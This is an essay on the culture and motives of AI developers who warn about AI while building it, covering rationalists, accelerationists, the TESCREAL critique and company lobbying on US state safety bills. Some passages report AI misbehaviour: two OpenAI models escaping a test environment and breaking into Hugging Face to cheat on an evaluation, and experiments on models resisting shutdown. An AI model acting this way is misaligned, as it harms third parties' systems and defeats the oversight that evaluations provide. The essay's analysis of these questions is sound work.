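The people the essay describes also have plenty of hope and almost no fear, so it explains at most half of the dual position. Determinism is the part that carries over to AI. Amodei takes a determinist view when he says powerful AI was probably inevitable, but he doesn't assume that what is inevitable will be good, so he argues for taking part in its development.

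Barbrook and Cameron wrote only a little about AI itself. In a shorter version of their essay for the London magazine *Mute*, they described it as a search for a Golem, a strong and loyal slave, by rich Californians who couldn't manage without servants. They were sure that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines, which looks less certain now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

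Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, objects that critics like Barbrook and Cameron attribute an ideology to a social class without finding out how the ideology and the technology came together. He looks instead at one weekend in 1984. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a leading counterculture publication, had read Levy's book and invited the hackers to meet. About 150 of them came to Fort Cronkhite, just north of the Golden Gate Bridge.

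The programmers argued about whether a true hacker gives software away. Richard Greenblatt, from the early MIT group, insisted that programmers must always share their source code. Robert Woodhead would share his tools but not his games, because "that's my soul in that product". They never settled this, but they agreed that being a hacker was something to be proud of. Reporters repeated one guest's comparison with Woodstock, and one reporter called Brand a long-time supporter of hackers, though he had had little to do with the computer industry until shortly before. Turner concludes that organisers, programmers and journalists together created the image of the hip, rebellious hacker.

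Turner relies on press reports and what participants remembered later. His evidence about that weekend is much better than Barbrook and Cameron's evidence about a whole class, but one weekend can't explain a whole industry. His story also extends beyond California. Levy's first hackers were at MIT in 1959, so the habit of judging people by what they build is older than its Californian version.

People who gave their software away and people who sold it both left Fort Cronkhite identifying as hackers. Similarly, someone who trains frontier models and someone who wants governments to ban them can go to the same conferences and both describe their work as AI safety.

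### Where the enthusiasts and the alarmists met

Barbrook and Cameron complained in 1995 that European artists were copying the West Coast's "Extropian cult". The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. In the 1990s they ran an email list where subscribers discussed digital money, freezing the dead and copying minds into computers as practical projects. Bostrom and the teenage Yudkowsky posted to it. Most subscribers looked forward to superintelligence, but people on such lists were among the first to work out in detail what might go wrong, because few other people took the idea seriously enough to fear it. Yudkowsky, who changed his mind about superintelligence in these years, started his own list, and Legg posted there before he co-founded DeepMind.

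The rationalist community grew up around essays that Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 and around LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Its members try to reason better and hold more accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky hoped, among other things, that people who learned to do this would take the danger of AI seriously, and many did.

Effective altruism began in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers who asked how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Much of its early advice was about malaria nets and other help for very poor people. Some effective altruists later adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important ethical considerations. Trillions of people might live in the future if humanity survives, so a longtermist who thinks AI could cause extinction will make that risk one of their top priorities, even if it is fairly small.

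*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that these groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The paper studies four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings.

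In this story, the student joins a company that builds AI because they fear AI. They learn the fear from the club and the forums, and the career advice presents the job as a way to act on it. This explains the dual position better than the Californian Ideology does, because it accounts for both building AI and wanting to limit it. But the student is hypothetical, and Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to count how many people follow that path and how many decide to stay away.

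The community has also influenced which limits its members ask for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that safety researchers often define their field as preventing any harm from AI, but in practice tend to mean catastrophes caused by future systems. This makes work on bias or privacy look marginal, though it fits their definition. It may also partly explain why developers warn more about extinction than about, say, unfair loan decisions.

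Members of an epistemic community can still disagree a good deal. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is milder in its criticism than Ahmed and colleagues. It argues that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

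### What limits the optimists would accept

Andreessen's manifesto proposes no limits on AI. He trusts the market to discipline companies, because a seller who does badly has to improve or leave. VentureBeat pointed out that his list of enemies includes "trust and safety", which is the usual name for the departments that police a technology company's own products. But market discipline works by letting companies fail and learn, and that doesn't work when the failure is a catastrophe that kills the customers.

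He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But if other people get nearly all of an invention's benefits, they may also bear nearly all of its harms, and harm to others is the standard economic argument for regulating an industry.

His most serious argument is that slowing AI would be "a form of murder", since AI could save people who would otherwise die. Fortune asked in reply about the lives AI might end. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to roughly 20 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point (20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25%).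 Someone who puts that chance at 10% could easily think a year of safety work would cut it by more than a quarter of a point, but someone who puts it near zero could not. Calling delay murder therefore assumes that AI is safe, which is the point in dispute.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it online, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The founding *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. It treats life, intelligence and finally capitalism as results of this tendency, and argues that governments understand such a complicated system too poorly to steer it. Rules also reduce variety, it argues, and under a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, a population improves faster the more its members vary. It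 concludes that people should leave the market alone and help it go faster.

The argument from physics to policy fails because Fisher's theorem is about fitness, or reproductive success, and a thing can spread very well while being bad for everyone. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients.

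The e/acc notes oppose "over-regulating" technology without saying how much regulation would be suitable. Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, whereas e/acc, according to the notes, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life. Some accelerationists could therefore welcome a future in which machines replace us, an outcome that developers with the dual position consider catastrophic.

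Buterin offered an alternative, which he called d/acc, in his November 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". The d stands mainly for defence. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but he thought AI called for unusual care because it might become a new kind of mind that outcompetes us. He argued that people should choose the direction of technology as well as its speed, because some inventions make attacks easier and others make defence easier. He thought that where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, people need less protection from a powerful state. He would speed up vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and be much more careful with superintelligence.

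In January 2025 he added the limits he would accept, starting with legal liability for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips might need fresh permission every week from three international bodies to keep running. That is a stricter limit than most developers have asked for. d/acc's main weakness is that many technologies don't fall clearly on one side, as Clark's example of programming shows.

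In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) would also give up some technologies altogether. Nielsen is a physicist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a well-known online book about neural networks. He then began to doubt whether he should have done this work, and considered taking the book down or becoming an anti-AI activist. He calls the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching", because science is part of who he is.

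Nielsen's main worry is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but before physicists understood the nucleus, nobody would have guessed that pushing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Nielsen expects science to find such recipes eventually and superintelligence to find them sooner. Alignment would not solve this, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a doomsday cult. Where society can defend itself, he wants the defence to come first. If no defence is possible, he thinks people may have to suppress the branches of science that lead to the recipe.

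Andreessen, Buterin and Nielsen all call themselves optimists and work in or close to the technology industry, yet they disagree about whether any limit is acceptable. Their shared culture therefore can't determine their answers.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the resemblances matter more than this. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence, and cosmists want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.

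Gebru and Torres's argument in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* begins with the people the movements share. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru and Torres then argue that both the "doomers" and the accelerationists want a future of immortal digital minds spreading through space, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Finally, they trace transhumanism back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement keeps many of the eugenicists' prejudices and uses talk of safety to escape accountability.

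The history has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. But a belief's origins don't make it false, and Huxley's opinions have no bearing on whether a developer can control its models.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. Both men assume, for example, that the future will get very strange very quickly and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan accuses Torres of treating everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Globaia, whose guide to the bundle follows Gebru and Torres's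 paper, also notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of it. The e/acc notes reject transhumanism as too attached to the human form.

They also disagree about whether the fear depends on strange philosophy. Gebru remembers someone telling her more than ten years earlier that even a tiny chance of extinction from AI outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Brennan replies that hardly anyone reasons this way, because most people who worry about AI expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. The surveys support Brennan. The typical answer in 2023 was a 5% chance of extinction, which is alarming even if we count only the people alive today.

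Gebru and Torres explain why so many developers assume that AI will change everything. But the bundle of ideologies they describe covers both Andreessen, who wants no limits, and Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, so it can't explain why Anthropic's founders chose a position between them.

### Karpf on sincere believers

Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings about AI are sincere but wrong, not just marketing. In his view, nearly everyone in AI safety is a rationalist, and the rationalists have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. He considers them ideologues whom the public shouldn't treat as impartial experts, because their careers, fortunes and love lives are all tied to the community.

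Karpf also argues that AI leaders keep building because each is convinced that humanity's fate depends on his company finishing first. He says rationalists want the industry to regulate itself because they believe they are more gifted than everyone else. Karpf expects them to break any promise that becomes inconvenient. He would rather slow the industry by fighting its data centres, and he looks forward to its financial collapse.

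He is right that insiders' opinions are not independent. A person whose friends and income come from a community has a lot to lose by abandoning its beliefs, so a thousand worried insiders are much weaker evidence than a thousand strangers who reached the same view separately. His point about self-regard also supports Buterin's objection that everyone in a race thinks they are the good side.

But the claim that almost everyone worried about AI is a rationalist is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which serious concern was common among researchers who were mostly academics. Karpf is also wrong that rationalists want the industry to regulate itself. Yudkowsky, who founded the community, supports an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it, and Brennan defends him on this.

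Karpf's argument can also apply to people who aren't worried. Nielsen suggests that intuitions about catastrophe come from years of training in a particular field. Physicists and chemists have a feel for how much undiscovered power the material world may hold, whereas economists have a feel for scarcity and tend to dismiss the risk. If a belief is suspect because people learned it in a subculture, the economists' calm is suspect too. The better test is evidence that outsiders can check, such as whether models resist shutdown in experiments and how much of their own code they write.

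### London, Toronto, Montreal and China

If Silicon Valley's culture causes AI developers to argue for both building AI and limiting it, developers elsewhere should do so less often. Many of them also argue for both, but few are as separate from California as their locations suggest.

DeepMind's founders started their company in London, but they had ties to Yudkowsky's email list and the Singularity Summit, so the company is a poor test of Silicon Valley's influence. The transhumanist community was online, so people could join it from anywhere. Some of what critics call Silicon Valley's culture began in Oxford, including effective altruism and Bostrom's institute.

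Hinton is a better test because he had spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and wasn't part of the rationalist community when he became alarmed. *Should we be afraid of AI?* recounts that he quit Google in 2023 because he had come to believe that models like ChatGPT were developing humanlike intelligence faster than he had expected. He had also concluded that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. When *The New York Times* asked about his life's work, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Although he knew the industry well after ten years at Google, he reached his fear through his own research.

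Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal and became worried at about the same time. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals. He therefore holds a version of the dual position, that people should build some kinds of AI and hold back from others. He too had some contact with the worried community, since Krueger did his doctorate at the institute Bengio founded.

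In March 2024 leading Chinese scientists met Hinton, Bengio and others in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Yao had taught for decades at American universities, Zhang had worked for Microsoft, and a Berkeley nonprofit helped to organise the talks. But by then both men had spent many years in China, where approval from California could do little for them.

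The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models, published a risk framework in July 2025 that covers loss of control and sets red lines. Reuters reported that in November Chen Deli of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, told a conference that he was very positive about the technology but expected its effect on society to be negative. His main concern was jobs, so this is only a mild form of the dual position.

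China has its own enthusiasm for building. Barbrook, talking to Schneider, recalled a documentary in which a Shenzhen start-up had a quotation from Mao on its wall, and joked about a "Shenzhen ideology" that mixes Maoism with start-up capitalism. Ahmed argues in *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* that much of the American field's urgency comes from fear that China will build artificial general intelligence first. If so, one of the strongest pressures on Californian developers comes from American politics in general and would exist even without hacker and hippie culture.

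Silicon Valley's culture is therefore not necessary for someone to support both building AI and limiting it. Good held a similar position in England in 1965. The culture better explains what people do once they hold this position. Hinton resigned, Bengio started a nonprofit to build a different kind of AI, and the Chinese scientists signed a statement. In the Bay Area, by contrast, people who feared AI repeatedly founded companies to build it.

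When worried researchers in Silicon Valley start AI companies, the available funding may matter as much as the norms. California has far more investors who will put hundreds of millions of dollars into a new AI company, so a researcher there has a chance to start one that a researcher in Montreal mostly lacks. DeepMind's founders also wanted to build AI, and they were in London, but they found an important early investor in California.

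## Whether warnings serve the companies' interests

A frontier developer needs a lot of money from investors, so its leaders have a commercial reason to care how their warnings sound. Many critics think commercial motives explain why the companies talk about danger at all. Some believe that warnings advertise how powerful the product is, and others that warnings win regulation that shuts out competitors. Still others think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, or that warnings attract staff and customers who care about safety.

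Any of these effects could help a company even if its leaders believe their own warnings. To tell whether they do, we need cases where leaders who fear AI would act differently from leaders who issue warnings for commercial gain.

### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that helps advertise a technology by repeating inflated claims about it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes the word from the writer Cory Doctorow, who applies it to Meta. Doctorow argues that critics who warn that Meta's advertising can control people's minds are repeating what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would like investors to believe. Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics, but Vice later interviewed him about AI, where the company that makes the product often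 issues the warning too.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. In his view, investors who pay record prices for AI companies want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation fits that belief. Such a machine would also seem capable of routine office work, such as dealing with emails.

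If warnings about danger help sell AI, one would expect companies to put them in advertisements and repeat them most when they need money. A company that is really frightened would be expected to warn mostly people who can do something, such as lawmakers, and to warn them more often as its models become more dangerous.

AI companies' advertisements don't fit well with the theory that their warnings are marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. The companies seem to advertise convenience to customers, though investors may respond to a different message.

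Altman's 2023 appearance before Congress doesn't fit the theory that AI leaders warn of extinction to advertise AI's power, or the theory that they warn because they are frightened. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, notes that he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as possible concerns, but not the threat to human existence that he had described in 2015. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. Either motive would have given him reason to raise the threat at the hearing, where he had a large audience that included people who could pass laws about it.

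The timing of the 2026 warnings looks suspicious. In June Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public days earlier. In September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned in December. By then both companies were preparing to sell shares, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

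But developers also had more to fear in those months. In July two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that OpenAI soon afterwards paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A company would have given more warnings in 2026 whether it was frightened or about to sell shares, so we can't infer the motive from the timing.

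Securities law also affects when companies warn about risks. In the United States, investors can sue a company that hid serious risks when it sold them shares, so its lawyers may want it to describe those risks whether or not doing so helps sales. This explains the risk disclosures in a prospectus better than it explains essays about human extinction.

The terms of the slowdown Anthropic proposed in June are more informative than the timing. Investors would value a young company at nearly a trillion dollars only if they expected it to grow very fast, and a slowdown would threaten that growth. But Anthropic wanted the slowdown only if competitors around the world agreed to it and someone could enforce it, so it could make the proposal without expecting to lose any revenue soon.

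OpenAI's tone has changed more than Anthropic's. Altman's posts in 2015 were alarming, and his testimony in 2023 was milder. In 2025 OpenAI lobbied against a California safety law, but by September 2026 its chief global affairs officer was asking governments for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributes OpenAI's support for some bills it had not previously endorsed to a recent jump in AI's capabilities. This is plausible, but the same sequence would be expected if the share offering were behind the change. The marketing theory is therefore harder to rule out for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which has asked for regulation for years.

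### Rules that shut out competitors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect a company from its competitors. On 14 October 2025 he responded to Clark's essay about optimism and fear by writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

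Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei publicly rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

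Safety rules can protect large companies because many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If monitoring and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create such a "moat". OpenAI had used the same argument a year earlier to oppose state rules, warning California's governor that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can.

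The main state laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 requires developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers above the same threshold to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The relative burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold, but giants such as Google and Meta can afford to comply as easily as their competitors OpenAI and Anthropic.

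A company that wanted regulation to hold back its competitors would welcome rules that it could afford to follow more easily than they could. It would also try to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with its paid ones. A company that feared the dangers of AI would support rules that burden it, especially rules that let outsiders check its work. Both companies might support the same bill, so judging a company's motives requires looking at its positions on several bills.

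Tong reports in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content* that OpenAI joined the industry's campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test some of their models for safety. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had happened. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

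The two companies also took opposite sides in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, including those involving biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would only have needed to publish a safety plan and not cause the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Gabriel Weil called this approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). An Anthropic lobbyist called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the company supported a different bill, on safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI replied that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

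The table shows who would have borne the cost of each proposal, and how the companies responded.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Supported | Lobbied against it in 2025, asked California to toughen it in 2026 |
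| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Victims of a catastrophe, who could rarely sue | Opposed | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Supported | Supported |
| Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Supported | Opposed, preferring the Illinois version |

OpenAI at first resisted three of the four proposals that would have put new duties on developers. Sacks's capture theory doesn't predict this, because a company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would have welcomed the proposals. OpenAI's record looks more like that of an ordinary company that wants less regulation and liability. Lehane also argues that safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

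Some people at OpenAI have also reportedly paid to fight state regulation. In a letter to a member of Congress, the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) listed allies of President Trump at OpenAI among the funders of Leading the Future. This political group was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections and wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Tech Oversight was campaigning against this plan. If its list is accurate, funding such a group would be a strange choice for anyone hoping strict rules would keep out competitors.

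The theory fits Anthropic better, since the company eventually supported all four proposals. But it also opposed SB 3444, which would have protected Anthropic and everyone else from lawsuits. This is some evidence of sincerity, though not very strong, because experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

Regulation might still help the largest companies even if nobody intended it to. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests and a legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Such a rule might have that effect if only a few companies could pass the tests. It might also prevent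 a catastrophe, and lawmakers would have to weigh both effects whatever Amodei's motives are.

### OpenAI and outside evaluators

OpenAI's record on letting outsiders check its models is the best test of its sincerity. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days and publish the results. The state could not use the findings to halt development. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that Anthropic called the measure the strongest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to follow Illinois instead.

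The Illinois audits are much easier to pass than the Massachusetts evaluations would be. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether a company has kept to its own safety standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous a model is, whatever its developer had promised.

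Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts version would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it several times a year. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could defend computer systems against attack. This concern is fair, since the evaluations would take up engineers' time. But OpenAI made this argument a few weeks after its own models had broken into another company, a problem that a check as basic as Fowler's car inspection would not have found.

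OpenAI and Google both opposed a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations of AI models. OpenAI wrote to the state's legislators on 18 and 19 August, asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training. OpenAI would mostly do this monitoring itself, as it had already begun to do, whereas independent evaluators would assess its models under the Massachusetts proposal.

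OpenAI has a principled reason for the distinction. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) warned states against "mission creep" and argued that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts, who have access to secret information. A single competent federal evaluator might well review models better than fifty states. But no federal law required such reviews. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had turned to the states because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Asking states to wait for the federal government therefore meant that nobody would do the reviews, at least for a while.

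In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, cited Massachusetts as an example of technology companies "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. OpenAI responded in the same article that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Bores had sponsored New York's own safety bill, and in November 2025 trade groups were pressing the governor to reject it, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

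His charge is only partly fair to OpenAI. The company did support the Illinois law, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, one of its regular critics. In September it also endorsed a California bill to create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. But in the same post Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it the year before.

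Anthropic has lost little so far by supporting the Massachusetts plan. The provision is part of a larger economic bill that the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July, and it will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). If it passed, the fines would reach only $3 million, according to the Chinese financial news report *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (CFi.CN, 2026). That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for Anthropic. The greater risk to Anthropic would be a public report concluding that its models were dangerous, which a company that warned of danger only for effect would have good reason to avoid.

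### Attention to present harms

Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, she complained that people were again discussing existential risk and neglecting existing dangers. Her main example was military AI, which "already" kills people. The report adds other subjects that companies might prefer to avoid, such as surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres. Companies may be more comfortable debating extinction, which none of them has caused, than the recent effects of their own products.

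The distraction theory predicts that companies will avoid talking about present harms and oppose rules on them. Companies sincerely concerned about extinction would also talk about it more than about other harms, since they think it is worse, but they would have no reason to hide the others.

The record on this test is mixed. Altman's list for Congress in 2023 was almost entirely about present harms, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill that would have made developers liable when a model seriously harms a child, and OpenAI endorsed a California bill on chatbots for children in September 2026. Amodei's June essay proposed wage insurance for workers who lose out to AI and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. But in the same essay he called opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries. People near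 a data centre who worry about their water or electricity bills might reasonably think he was changing the subject.

The theory also assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have time for only a few bills a year and may spend it on whatever the companies are talking about. Shoker's complaint is therefore strongest as a point about legislators' time.

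### Staff and customers

Soares and Yudkowsky mention another possible motive, that chief executives want to win over worried researchers and lawmakers by posing as the "good guys". There is better evidence for this than for the other theories, because the companies themselves partly admit it. Amodei says approvingly that job candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices. Lehane writes that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it, and that widespread adoption depends partly on strong safeguards. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and posted a call for a pause, the Associated Press reported that the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders, just when they needed new capital.

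A company that wanted only to reassure people would say that AI is dangerous but that it has the danger under control. Some warnings are much less reassuring. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon's resignation that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Neither remark would reassure a bank choosing a supplier, but both could still help with hiring, because an unsolved problem might attract talented alignment researchers.

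Warning about AI to attract employees also works best when the concern is real. New employees can see within weeks whether a company does the safety work it advertised, and if it doesn't, they can leave and say so. If a company hires hundreds of people because they fear AI, the concern will be real among many of its employees, whatever its founders believed at the start.

### Alexander's rebuttal

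In October 2026 Scott Alexander called the marketing, distraction and capture theories all "clearly false". He argues that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are as worried as those who work there, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real.

For the first argument, Alexander relies on the high level of concern in Grace's 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. He also cites Hinton, Bengio and former employees who gave up large sums to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this might have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence when he says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. The argument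 is still very strong against the claim that the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't explain why a company publicises that danger in a particular month or links it to a particular bill.

His argument about dates is strong for Amodei, who was already worried in 2013, but weaker for Altman. It shows where the leaders' beliefs came from, but a company's public statements also pass through lobbyists, lawyers and marketing staff, most of whom had no view on superintelligence in 2013. The early warnings therefore do little to explain why OpenAI opposed one audit bill and supported another.

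Much evidence suggests that warnings are poor strategy. Other industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, spent decades denying the danger. AI is already very unpopular with the American public, as Serazio notes, and telling people that it might kill them seems unlikely to make it more popular. A company that wants favorable regulation also needs allies in government, but *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described how Anthropic's views had made the administration hostile to it. Sacks has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and AI companies have also faced federal subpoenas and an antitrust suit.

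However, companies sometimes adopt poor strategies, so a company may have issued warnings out of self-interest even if they served it badly. The results have not been obviously poor, either. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars in June 2026, after five years of warnings, and several states had passed laws of the kind it wanted. A warning that annoys the White House can also appeal to investors and job candidates.

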